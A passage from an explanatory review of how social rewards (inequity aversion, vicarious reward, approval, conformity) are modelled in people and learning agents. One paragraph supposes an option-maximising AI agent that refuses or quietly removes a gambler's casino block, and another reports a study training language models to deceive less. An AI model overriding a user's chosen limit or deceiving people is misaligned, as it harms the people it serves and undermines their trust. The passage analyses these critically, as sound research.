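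Fehr and Schmidt accept that these results contradict the linear model, and suggest that people's dislike of being ahead grows faster than the gap. For example, if the dislike equals one sixteenth of the square of the gap, the best gift out of 10 dollars is 3. This solves the problem, but a different curve could produce almost any gift up to half, so the curve explains little unless it also predicts what people do in other games.

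Because the other person has had no chance to misbehave, both models assume that the dictator cares only about who ends up with what. Letting dictators take money from the other person as well as give it would test this more basic assumption. A dictator who gives 2 dollars when she can only give should still give 2 when she can also take, because the extra option doesn't change what her gift achieves. If she gave less, part of her motive must have been to avoid the meanest option available.

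Information poses a similar problem. Suppose Ben can choose option A, which pays him 6 dollars, or option B, which pays him 5. A coin toss has settled whether A leaves a stranger with 1 dollar and B leaves her with 5, or the reverse. Ben can find out by clicking a button, which costs nothing. If his β is 0.5 and he doesn't look, A is worth 4.5 to him on average and B is worth 4, so he picks A. If he looks, he can choose B when A would leave the stranger with 1 dollar, and his average utility rises to 5.25. The model implies that anyone who would choose the fair option if they knew the facts should click.

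Many people don't care how outcomes are shared. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, found that people behaved significantly less generously when they could leave the link between their actions and the outcomes uncertain. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that participants were acting for the experimenters' benefit. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* discusses this behaviour as strategic ignorance and adds that people can maintain biased beliefs more easily when their peers share them.

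These results are a reason to doubt that α and β are stable tastes. A woman might split 10 dollars evenly with a stranger in a laboratory yet never ask who made her cheap shirts or what they earned. An economist would estimate a high β from the first behaviour and a low one from the second. She may care about the garment workers' pay but prefer not to know about it, or she may mainly want to avoid seeing herself as unfair. Adding a penalty for knowingly causing harm would let the model fit both behaviours, but β would then measure only part of what made her generous in the laboratory.

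Behaviour can also change because people compare themselves with someone new. Fehr and Schmidt cite evidence that workers in firms without unions compare their pay only within the firm, whereas unions make comparisons across firms. A worker who joins a union may start to resent her pay even if her α stays the same.

Fehr and Schmidt propose a direct test: estimate each person's parameters in one game, then use them to predict what the same person does in another. Their own evidence is weaker because it compares populations. The parameter distribution they fitted to ultimatum offers implies that about 40% of players in the dictator game will give half and 60% will give nothing, which matches neither of the two dictator experiments. Until estimates can predict the same person's behavior across games, it is safer to treat them as summaries of how people behave in a particular kind of situation.

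### Learning agents that dislike inequality

Fehr and Schmidt's function might make a useful reward for artificial agents even if it describes people poorly. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), using groups of five agents that learned by trial and error. The agents gathered apples, each worth a reward of 1, in two grid worlds. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area that the agents pick bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

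Hughes and colleagues gave each agent a running total that faded a little at every step and rose whenever the agent earned a reward. They compared these totals because agents rarely eat apples at exactly the same moment, so comparing rewards at a single step would make little sense. An agent's overall reward was what it had just earned, minus α times its average shortfall and β times its average lead in these totals. The best results came with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. This β is much smaller than the values for people, but the penalty applied again at every step until the agent's lead faded.

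Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, a dislike of being ahead solved the problem, and in groups where all five agents had it, two consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste. A dislike of being behind didn't help there, since fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive. But in Harvest, where agents only need to hold back, one agent that disliked being behind could sustain the orchard by fining those that picked too much. It played the same part as the lone punisher in Fehr and Schmidt's model. However, the group lost a huge part of its earnings to fines.

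Timing explains much of the benefit. Picking too many apples brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, and learning agents struggle to connect the damage to the overpicking. Inequality appears as soon as one agent starts to overpick, so a penalty for inequality gives agents feedback before the damage appears. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

Agents that disliked being ahead were also easy to exploit, so cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to share this dislike. In a separate two-player game, agents that disliked being behind destroyed a richer player's apples although they gained nothing from it. Most of Charness and Rabin's participants declined to reduce a richer player's payoff in this way, even when it cost them nothing. Hughes and colleagues also cite typical human gifts of 10 to 50% in the dictator game as support for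 inequity aversion, but the linear version their agents use predicts only gifts of nothing or half. Their experiments show how this reward affects simple learning agents, but provide little evidence that people have it.

### How selection could produce such rewards

Hughes and colleagues found their α and β by trying many values. For similar rewards to evolve, individuals who have them must leave more offspring than those who don't. *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2018) models this process with pairs of individuals who repeatedly choose whether to help each other.

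Imagine two neighbours who can each help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so if both help, each gains 2. Each neighbour inherits four numbers that determine how rewarding she finds each of the four possible outcomes. She learns from these rewards, but her number of offspring depends on the real payoffs. A pair can settle into always repeating one outcome only if both neighbours find it rewarding. Someone who dislikes helping a neighbour who never helps back will therefore learn to stop, even without an explicit rule about returning favours.

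Conditional rewards of this kind did well in simulations, where the successful types typically enjoyed mutual help and disliked being exploited. Individuals who found helping rewarding regardless of their partner's behavior fared worse, because every other type in the mathematical analysis could invade a population of them. They persisted only in certain mixed populations. Selfish rewards remained common, at about 15 to 20% of the simulated history. When relationships lasted only ten rounds, the selfish type was the most common, because conditional helpers had too little time to learn to stop helping selfish partners.

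Dridi and Akçay then let selection act on how much individuals valued their partner's payoff and how much they disliked inequality. When help was worth little compared with its cost, individuals evolved to dislike both their partner's success and inequality. These two dislikes add up when an individual is behind and partly cancel out when she is ahead, so she minds inequality more when she is behind, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed. When help was worth more, both dislikes weakened and individuals came to value outcomes in which both partners did well. Mutual help still did not become more common, and more often one partner helped and the other didn't.

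Selection on individuals works less well in groups. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) returned to Cleanup and Harvest but let the social part of the reward evolve. Each agent used a small neural network to convert the recent rewards of all five players into an extra reward for itself. When the researchers formed groups at random and selected each network by its own agent's score in the game, the agents did no better than selfish ones in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest, because an agent with a more selfish reward could benefit from the others' restraint.

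Cooperation emerged when cooperative agents played mostly with each other. It also emerged in random groups if all five players used the same reward network and selection favoured networks that raised the group's total score. No player could then outscore the others by having a more selfish reward. These agents did as well as the earlier ones with hand-built inequity aversion. Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that follow it do well.

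The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding, while Harvest seemed to require a more complex function that also discouraged overpicking. As with the hunger and thirst rewards that Singh and colleagues studied, the best reward depended on the environment. Wang and colleagues let every agent observe exactly how much reward the others received, whereas people must judge this from signs such as a smile or a frown, which can be ambiguous or false.

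## Rewards that depend on another person's wellbeing

Apples and dollars are easy to count, but people often care about less tangible things, such as whether a friend is in pain or a child is enjoying a party. Vicarious reward is reward that an agent receives because another agent fares well or badly. In its simplest form, the agent's total is:

total reward = own reward + w × estimated reward of the other

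The weight w measures how much the other's wellbeing matters to the agent. Suppose a man hears his neighbour crying on the stairs. He is tired, so going out to talk to her would lower his own wellbeing by 2 units, but he estimates that it would raise hers by 6. If his w is 0.5, his reward for going out is −2 + 0.5 × 6 = 1, so he goes. If his w is 0.2, the reward is −0.8 and he stays inside. His reward depends on his estimate of her feelings, so with a w of 0.5 he will go out even if she would much rather be left alone.

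### Knowing, feeling and wanting

Researchers use the word "empathy" for several parts of this process, and *The effect of psilocybin on empathy and prosocial behavior* notes that they have no agreed definition. They often distinguish cognitive empathy, understanding another person's perspective, from emotional or affective empathy, feeling what the other person feels. Wanting the other person to feel better is different from both. A con man may understand how lonely a widow is and use this to get her savings. A passer-by may feel sick at the sight of an injured cyclist and hurry away. A surgeon may badly want her patient's pain to end without feeling it herself.

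In the formula, the estimate represents knowing what the other person feels, and a positive w represents wanting them to feel better. The formula has no term for sharing the feeling, though sharing it may be how the brain produces the reward. If the neighbour's crying makes the man miserable, comforting her will relieve him, but so will putting on headphones. A reward that comes only from shared distress therefore favours helping when helping is easier than escaping.

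Someone could plausibly have one of these abilities without the others. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a review of ways to alter empathy with drugs, brain stimulation and training, reports that empathy's component processes rely on partly separate brain circuits.

### Learning to earn money for a stranger

Lockwood, Apps and colleagues combined a learning task with brain scans to find out whether people learn to benefit others in the same way as they learn to benefit themselves (*Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, 2016). Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues later gave the same kind of task to people with brain damage (*Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, 2025).

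In the version by Gueguen and colleagues, participants repeatedly choose between two unfamiliar symbols. One symbol yields 100 points 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, and participants have to learn which is which. The points become money for the participant in 48 trials, become money for a stranger in another 48, and are worth nothing in the remaining 48. Beforehand, the participant and the stranger wave gloved hands at each other around a door. The experimenters tell participants that the stranger doesn't know about the extra money, so participants can't expect gratitude. The stranger is actually a colleague of the experimenters, but no participant reported suspecting this.

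Lockwood and colleagues found that the prediction-error rule from the canteen example also describes how people learn on someone else's behalf. Activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small region near the front of the brain, tracked the prediction errors when participants earned money for the stranger, but not when they earned money for themselves or points for no one. More empathic participants learned faster for the stranger.

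Brain damage can provide evidence about whether a region is necessary for this learning, which scans cannot show. Gueguen and colleagues compared 28 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which includes the subgenual region, with 21 patients with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. The first group chose less accurately for the stranger, relative to how they did when nobody benefited, and learned less from unexpectedly good outcomes. Damage to the subgenual region specifically disrupted learning for the stranger. The groups did not differ significantly in self-reported empathy, so a person may report normal concern for others and still have trouble learning what helps them.

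However, w affects how reliably someone chooses the better symbol for a stranger, not how fast she learns which one is better. If a participant values the stranger's money at 40% of her own, the values she learns in the stranger's trials will be 40% as large, but she will need the same number of trials to learn them. With learned values of 0.75 and 0.25 and a β of 5, the softmax formula predicts that she will choose the better symbol 92% of the time for herself. For the stranger, the values shrink to 0.3 and 0.1, and she will choose it only 73% of the time. A lower learning rate for the stranger must have some other cause, such as paying less attention, so it is not a measure of w.

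A low learning rate does not always mean poor performance, either. *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* found that young people with more cognitive empathy performed better for others but had lower learning rates. When the odds stay fixed, someone with a low learning rate averages over more trials and is less easily misled by a few unlucky ones. However, Lockwood and colleagues reported faster learning in more empathic people, so the relation between empathy and learning rates is still unclear. The task also requires no sacrifice, so a person with a very small w could do well at it.

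### The price of a stranger's pain

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) tested how much money people would give up to spare themselves or someone else pain. They put 160 people into 80 anonymous pairs, each with a decider and a receiver, and adjusted mildly painful electric shocks to each person's pain threshold. Alone in a room, the decider made about 150 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The decider always got the money, but the shocks went to the decider in half the choices and to the receiver in the other half. At the end, the experimenters carried out one of the choices.

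Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, a summary of the experiment, gives the average prices.

| | Shocks to the decider | Shocks to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent one shock | 20p | 40p |
| Money required to accept one more shock | 30p | 50p |

The model that best explained these choices, which Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe, gives the more harmful option this value:

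V = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

The parameter κ, between 0 and 1, measures a person's aversion to harm, and takes one value for her own pain and another for the receiver's. She is indifferent between accepting and refusing extra shocks when each one earns her κ / (1 − κ) pounds. The prices for accepting more shocks therefore correspond to a κ of about 0.23 for herself and 0.33 for the receiver. If she is offered an extra £4 for ten more shocks, she will accept when she gets the shocks, because the option is worth about 0.77 to her, and refuse when the receiver gets them, because it is then worth about −0.67.

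If we read these prices as vicarious reward, the w for a stranger's pain is between 1.7 and 2, so people care more about the stranger's pain than about their own. This would be surprising, because the same participants gave an average of only 20% of their winnings to charity.

People may demand more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves largely because they dislike profiting from harm, perhaps out of guilt or expected blame. Yu and colleagues reasoned that such people might either find the stranger's pain worse than their own or find money less attractive when they earn it by hurting someone. A later brain-scanning study fits the second explanation. The larger the difference between a person's two prices, the weaker the response in the upper part of the striatum to money earned by shocking the stranger. The difference did not correlate with how strongly any brain region responded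 to the stranger's pain compared with the person's own.

The two explanations predict different choices when there is no profit. Someone who gives a stranger's pain a high weight should pay to reduce it whether that means gaining less or losing more, while someone who dislikes tainted money has less reason to pay when there is no money to gain. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* reports that the preference for sparing the stranger effectively disappeared when the choices combined shocks with losses instead of gains. A dose of oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in the brain, restored the preference and made participants more likely to see the task as harming someone. The result for losses fits the tainted-money explanation, although losses may also change how people think about the choice in other ways.

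People also seem less generous when they have to suffer for someone else's gain. Volz, in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, calls the principle behind participants' choices "egoistically biased altruism". The basic finding about profit and pain has better support. Yu and colleagues cite several experiments that replicated it. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online version with imaginary shocks, in which participants chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials when the stranger would be shocked and 37% when they would be shocked themselves. But an observer who took a w of 2 from these experiments would badly overestimate how much most people will give up to help a stranger whose suffering they did not cause.

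### Simulated agents that share food

In a simulation, researchers can set w directly and see what behaviour follows. Yoshida and Man did this in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), using agents that earn reward when their drive falls, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. They drew on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh with a monkey that had none.

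One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other agent, the Partner, which cannot act at all. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor, which differ in whether it can observe the Partner's energy and in whether its own drive depends on it. In the versions with this dependence, which they call coupling, the Possessor's drive is:

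D = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

| Version | Observes Partner's energy | Coupled to Partner | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | yes | no | rarely passes food |
| Affective | no | yes | passes food often, needed or not |
| Full | yes | yes | passes food more when the Partner needs it |

An agent's drive is about 3.0 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. If the Partner is low, passing it food reduces a coupled Possessor's drive by half the difference, about 1.47. A well-fed Possessor that passes the food instead of eating it has a 10% chance of becoming low itself, which lowers its reward by 0.29 on average. A coupled Possessor that looks one step ahead should therefore feed a hungry Partner. An uncoupled Possessor would take the same risk for no reward, even if it could see that the Partner was starving. It also loses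 no reward when the Partner's death ends the run, because an agent that is always full has no drive left to reduce.

In this first environment, therefore, the failure of observation alone follows almost directly from the reward function. Two other environments tested whether coupled agents could also learn longer sequences of helpful actions. In one, the Possessor had to carry food from one end of a row of five positions to the Partner at the other. In the other, both agents moved freely around a field. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move until the other fed it, and a random accident could reduce either agent's energy to that level at any time. Coupled agents learned to help in both environments. In one run, an agent collected food and took it to its immobile partner, which could then move again.

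The field is a stronger test than the cage because even a selfish agent there has a reason to keep its partner alive, as it may need rescuing later. Uncoupled agents still did not learn to help, but this may only be because the benefit was too rare and too delayed for this learning method to discover, with accidents having a probability of 0.0005 per step.

No agent in these simulations could reduce its vicarious distress by looking away. In the affective version, the Partner's hunger raised the Possessor's drive even though the Possessor could not see it. An artificial agent in the real world would not have this direct connection to anyone's body.

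### Reading a partner's state from the outside

Yoshida and Man (2025) removed this direct access in a second paper, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Each agent now had a display, something like a facial expression, made up of five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from the agent's energy. The Possessor could see only the Partner's display and had to infer the Partner's energy from it.

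The Possessor has access to both its own energy and its own display, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to recover the energy from the display. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's display and uses the resulting estimate in the coupled drive in place of the Partner's true energy, which it is never given.

In the row of five positions, coupled agents with a trained decoder kept themselves and the Partner alive for an average of 2,147 steps when they used the decoded energy only in their drive. The average was 2,625 to 2,812 steps when they also received information about the Partner as an observation. Agents that only observed the Partner lasted about 350 steps, which is roughly how long a Partner that starts at its setpoint can survive without food.

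Coupled agents helped even when their decoder was untrained and its output essentially arbitrary. They survived for 1,628 steps in the affective version and about 1,150 in the full version. The margins of error for the untrained decoders are around 800 steps, so it is unclear whether training made a difference in the affective version. Yoshida and Man did not see the same effect in the food-sharing cage and suggest that it arises in the row because energy there is a continuous quantity. Even an inaccurate decoder may show an improvement in the Partner's state when the Partner eats, which would be enough to reward feeding it.

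The decoder works because both agents have the same display network. Yoshida and Man justify this by pointing out that animals of one species show emotions in similar ways. But even people differ in how they show emotions. A boy who laughs when he is nervous will look happy to a classmate who laughs only when she is amused. The problem is much worse for an AI system, which has no face or stomach and so can't learn from its own experience what a hungry person looks like. It could learn this from people's reports instead, but then it would no longer be inferring others' states by analogy with its own.

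### Another's reward or another's choices

An agent that feeds its partner has a simple goal, because the partner's drive depends on a single quantity. People want many things, and researchers have proposed different ways to define what an altruistic machine should increase for them.

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes training an AI on the other person's reward. He defines kindness as the motivation to maximise the reward functions of all the individuals the AI knows of, for all time. In a conversation, a language model would write a reply and then swap the name labels, so that it reads the exchange from the user's position. It would predict the user's response, estimate the reward the user receives and use that estimate as the training reward for its own reply. Because the model cannot observe the user's reward, it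 has to assume that the user's reward function resembles its own.

Suppose an assistant has learned to find completed tasks rewarding, and a man tells it that he is stuck on a crossword. When it imagines being him, it concludes that the full solution would bring the most reward, so it gives him every answer when he only wanted a hint. More of the same training would not correct the mistake, because the assistant would score its reply by its own taste each time. A perfect estimate of his reward would solve this problem, but the assistant might still pursue pleasure at the expense of other things people want. The sum also gives no weight to anyone the AI does not know of. Hewson has not tested the proposal and acknowledges leaving open how the AI would infer other people's reward functions.

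An alternative approach does not require knowing what people want. Hewson reports that Franzmeyer and colleagues define altruism as maximising the possible states of another agent, which roughly means giving it as many options as possible. An agent with this goal will open a closed door for a woman waiting in a wheelchair without needing to know where she is going, even if her other preferences are completely unlike its own.

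People sometimes want fewer options. A man who gambles too much may ask his bank to block payments to casinos. The block reduces what he can do with his money, so an agent that maximises his options will refuse to set it up, or will quietly remove it. Counting options also gives them all equal weight, so ten more brands of toothpaste could matter more than one treatment for an illness. Designers could weight each option by how much the person values it, but the agent would then have to learn what the person values, which counting options was meant to avoid.

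### Making a language model treat self and other alike

Self-other overlap training changes how a model represents other people instead of giving it a target to maximise. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They give a language model pairs of matching texts, one about itself and one about someone else, and train it to make its internal activity on the two more similar. They hope that a model that represents others much as it represents itself will be less able to deceive them.

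In the main test, the model has a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another, and a would-be burglar asks which room to go to. An answer counted as deceptive if it sent him to the cheap object. After the training, deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% in one with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% in one with 78 billion. The training had little effect on the models' general abilities.

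These are large reductions, but honesty towards a burglar is weak evidence of concern for people's wellbeing. Someone who cared about the owner of the house might well lie. A model could also answer honestly because it no longer distinguishes the burglar's goals from its own, and so names the room it would choose in his place. This confusion would do harm in other situations, because a teacher has to keep track of what her pupil doesn't know, and a cook without allergies must remember that a guest has them. To show that the method produces something like care, researchers would need to test whether a trained model still distinguishes other people's knowledge and needs from its own, and whether it helps people when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

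### When another's distress does not cause distress

Coupling and self-other overlap both treat empathy as a kind of copying, in which the agent's state moves towards the other's. But people often feel something different from the person they are observing. When a stranger cries, we may feel pity, but when a bully cries because a teacher has caught him, his victims may be delighted. If a woman falls on the ice and a man laughs at her, she gets angry rather than amused. In each case, people understand what the other person feels, but their own feelings depend on who that person is and what has happened between them.

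A model can represent part of how people respond to misbehavior by lowering w, the weight they place on the offender's reward, as Charness and Rabin's model does. If a victim's w for a bully is −0.5 and she estimates his reward at −4, she gains a reward of 2. But a single number cannot capture the difference between pity and anger. Both can be unpleasant, but pity leads us to comfort someone and anger leads us to confront them. A fuller model would have to specify which reaction each situation triggers and what that reaction makes a person want to do.

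Designers who want a considerate machine would presumably leave out pleasure in a rival's misfortune. But they cannot fix w at a positive value for everyone, because the machine would then treat a bully's enjoyment as a reason to help him bully. Steven Byrnes's hypothesised Sympathy Reward is more selective than plain copying because it responds to the apparent happiness of people one regards as friends. Even so, a friend can enjoy something cruel, and an agent with only this reward would have no reason to object.

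## Rewards from approval and reputation

Reward from approval is reward that a person receives because someone else seems to think well of them. Steven Byrnes's hypothesised Approval Reward is an innate reward of this kind. For example, a man who brings soup to a sick neighbour may enjoy her thanks. He may also be glad to see her recover, but that pleasure depends on how she feels rather than on what she thinks of him.

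### Approval and a useful reputation

A good reputation also has practical uses. A neighbour who thinks well of a man may lend him her car or recommend him to a friend who is hiring. *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a review of brain research, notes that someone who helps in public may later receive help from a person who saw it. If a man cares only about such returns, he learns to value approval as he values a banknote, for what he can get with it. If approval is a reward in itself, he will want it even from people who can do nothing for him.

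His total reward for helping is then:

total reward = w × her wellbeing + a × her approval + later benefits − cost

As before, w measures how much her wellbeing matters to him, and a measures how much he values her approval for its own sake. Suppose the soup takes him 3 units of effort.

| Situation | Her wellbeing | Her approval | Later benefits | Total after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows who helped and can return the favour | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
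| She knows who helped but moves abroad tomorrow | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Nobody will ever know who helped | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

This man helps only in the first situation. If her approval were worth 2.5 to him, he would also help in the second. He would help in the third only if he valued her recovery at more than 3. People's behavior when nobody can know about it or return the favor therefore shows how far they act without approval or a useful reputation. To separate those two motives, researchers need observers who know what someone did but cannot return the favor.

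Habit complicates a test of whether a person helps when no favours will follow. If helping has brought him favours for years, it will have a high learned value, and he may go on helping for a while without them.

### How approval changes self-esteem

In *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017) studied how approval changes people's feelings about themselves from minute to minute. Forty participants each uploaded a personal profile. A week later, they lay in a brain scanner and saw verdicts on it, supposedly from 184 strangers but actually generated by a computer. The strangers belonged to four colour-coded groups, which approved of participants 85%, 70%, 30% and 15% of the time. Participants knew how the groups ranked by approval but not the percentages. For each stranger, they saw a name and colour, predicted the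 verdict and then saw a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After every two or three verdicts, they rated how good they felt about themselves at that moment.

The model starts from the social prediction error (SPE), which is the verdict minus the approval that the participant expected. A thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1. Each error slightly adjusts what the participant expects from that group, by the same rule as in the canteen example. Self-esteem after verdict t is:

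self-esteem(t) = w₀ + w₁ × Σ γ^(t−j) × SPE_j + noise

The sum covers every verdict j from the first to the latest. The parameter w₀ is the person's baseline self-esteem, w₁ measures how strongly surprises affect it, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long the effect lasts. The average values were about 0.73, 0.04 and 0.65.

Verdicts from the most approving group average 0.7. A participant who has learned this gets a prediction error of 0.3 from a thumbs-up, which raises her self-esteem by 0.012. A thumbs-down from the same group produces an error of −1.7 and lowers her self-esteem by 0.068. With the least approving group, a thumbs-down lowers it by 0.012 and a thumbs-up raises it by 0.068. These effects fade quickly. A change of 0.068 shrinks to 0.044 after one more verdict and to 0.005 after six.

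On average, the model accounted for about a third of the variation in a participant's ratings. It did better than a model in which self-esteem depends on the verdicts alone. Will and colleagues also tried adding a separate effect of expected approval, but the improvement was too small to justify the extra parameter. Expectations therefore seem to matter only as what people compare each verdict with. Mood, by contrast, rises as soon as people learn that they may gain something. In a control experiment, participants watched someone else receive the verdicts, and their own self-esteem did not follow the same pattern.

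Social prediction errors correlated with activity in the lower striatum and the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, the region that Lockwood and colleagues linked to learning on a stranger's behalf. Participants with low self-esteem and more symptoms of anxiety and depression tended to expect less approval and to react more strongly to surprises. This last result comes from an analysis that combined 20 measures from only 40 people, so it needs to be confirmed in a larger group.

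Low, Hopper and colleagues (2022), in *Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval*, proposed a model that also represents how certain people are about their chances of being liked. Suppose a woman has received one approval and three disapprovals from a group, so she expects one member in four to like her. Another approval raises her estimate to 40%. If she had started with ten approvals and thirty disapprovals, it would have risen only to about 27%. The researchers compare self-esteem to a speedometer because, in their model, it reflects how fast such estimates are changing. The new approval therefore raises her self-esteem more in the first case.

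Their model fitted better than the earlier one in a group of 60 people and again in a group of 61 recruited from the top and bottom 10% of self-esteem scores. Much of its advantage came from about a tenth of the participants. For most of the others, it fitted equally well or only slightly better. In both models, self-esteem depends more on changes in approval than on the level of approval.

Self-esteem is therefore unlikely to be the reward that people pursue. Once someone knows what to expect from her friends, her prediction errors average out to zero, so moving to a more approving circle would raise her self-esteem only until she got used to it. It makes more sense to treat approval as the reward and momentary self-esteem as a signal that helps people learn where they can get it. Will and colleagues similarly suggest that people use this signal to gauge their standing in new surroundings.

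### Praise and money in the brain

In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), Keise Izuma and colleagues scanned 19 people as they received money or learned that others thought well of them. Both rewards activated overlapping areas of the striatum. The researchers interpreted this as support for a "common neural currency", a single scale on which the brain compares different rewards. But the overlap does not show that approval is a primary reward, because people could find a good reputation rewarding only for the favours it brings, just as they find money rewarding because of what it buys.

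*Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum* (Izuma, Saito and Sadato, 2009) examined choices in which money and approval compete. For each of 78 charities, 23 participants decided twice whether to donate 500 yen (about 5 dollars) or keep it. Once they saw two observers, actually actors in a recording, who seemed to be watching their answers over a video link, and once they saw two empty chairs. At the end, the experimenters picked one decision at random and carried it out.

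People donated more often when they believed somebody was watching. Activity in the ventral striatum was especially high when they were about to donate in front of observers and when they were about to keep the money unobserved. This pattern would occur if people value money and social approval on a single scale, with approval making giving more attractive and the threat of disapproval making keeping the money less attractive.

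However, the experiment does not separate the desire for approval itself from the desire for the benefits it might bring. Izuma and colleagues told participants that they would do other tasks with the observers afterwards, to make the contact seem more meaningful, so a good impression might have been useful later. They also excluded five people whose data they could not analyse because these people had almost always made the same choice in some sessions. Three of the five had hardly ever refused to donate, so the sample may under-represent people who give whether or not anyone is watching.

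*Sincere praise and flattery* reports that the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, responded more to praise that participants had reason to believe than to flattery. This suggests that the reward depends on what people think the speaker believes. The result would also make sense if people valued praise for practical reasons, such as predicting who will help them, since flattery is a poor guide to that.

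### Posting for "likes"

*Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* links the brain's response to a better reputation with how much people use social media, where approval is shown as a number. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, used such numbers to study behaviour outside the laboratory. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people with their own model, based on a theory of how often animals press a lever for food, which treats a user's decision about when to post like an animal's decision about when to press.

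Posting again sooner takes more effort, but waiting means missing likes that another post would have earned. Suppose the effort is C/τ, where C is a constant and τ is the wait between posts, and the reward lost by waiting is R × τ, where R is the average rate of reward. The wait that minimises their sum is √(C/R), so a user who starts to earn likes at four times the old rate should wait half as long. Users in the model learn to adjust their wait by comparing the likes for each post, after allowing for effort and lost reward, with what they have come to expect, rather than by calculating the best wait.

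For about 70% of the 2,039 Instagram users, this model fitted better than one in which likes have no influence. Users waited about 18% (roughly eight hours) less between posts when the model estimated that their rate of reward was above its usual level. Because some people post on Instagram to make money, Lindström and colleagues also studied three forums where that is less likely, on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. Waits there were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter, respectively. One cluster of users barely responded to likes.

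Other causes could also explain these data. For example, a gardener may post more in June and also get more likes because her garden looks its best then. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted humorous pictures for 25 minutes and received likes that seemed to come from other participants. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

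Likes from strangers in a 25-minute session have almost no practical use, so this is better evidence than the Instagram data that approval is rewarding in itself. Still, the effect was modest, and likes may also have encouraged people by showing them that their pictures were funny. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that people also post to express themselves and to build relationships.

### Conformity as learning

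Disagreement can cost approval, so the wish for approval may also affect what people say and believe. Conformity means changing one's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour to match a group's. Haihambo, Layiwola and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness and social conformity*, liken it to reinforcement learning, because both involve a response to a mismatch. In the simplest version, the group's judgement takes the place of the reward in the learning rule:

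new judgement = old judgement + α × (group's judgement − old judgement)

If a woman rates a film 8 out of 10, her friends rate it 5 and her α is 0.3, her rating falls to 7.1.

Someone who lowers her rating of a film after hearing that her friends disliked it may think they know more about films, or she may be afraid that they will think less of her. If she has learned from them, she should still rate the film lower when she is alone, but she has no reason to if she only wants their approval. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group much less often when they could write their answers down privately, so much of their conformity depended on the group hearing what they said. When the right answer is less obvious, people have more reason to learn from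 each other.

The gap in the formula also differs from a prediction error. If the woman already knew that her friends dislike this kind of film, their rating doesn't surprise her, but the gap is still 3 points. The formula predicts that she will move towards them anyway, while a model that learns only from surprises predicts that she won't. Haihambo and colleagues point out that conformity and reinforcement learning both depend on the midbrain and on parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex. But these areas take part in many kinds of learning, so the overlap doesn't show whether people respond to the gap or to the prediction error, or whether they are seeking approval. The researchers also hypothesize that short-term loneliness makes people conform more and chronic loneliness makes them conform less.

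### Reputation in a public-good game

The inequity-averse agents described earlier played Cleanup, in which apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean the river. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 120 people played the same game in groups of five and were paid according to their scores. Every group played seven rounds in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and bars showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked the same, and people saw only their own bar.

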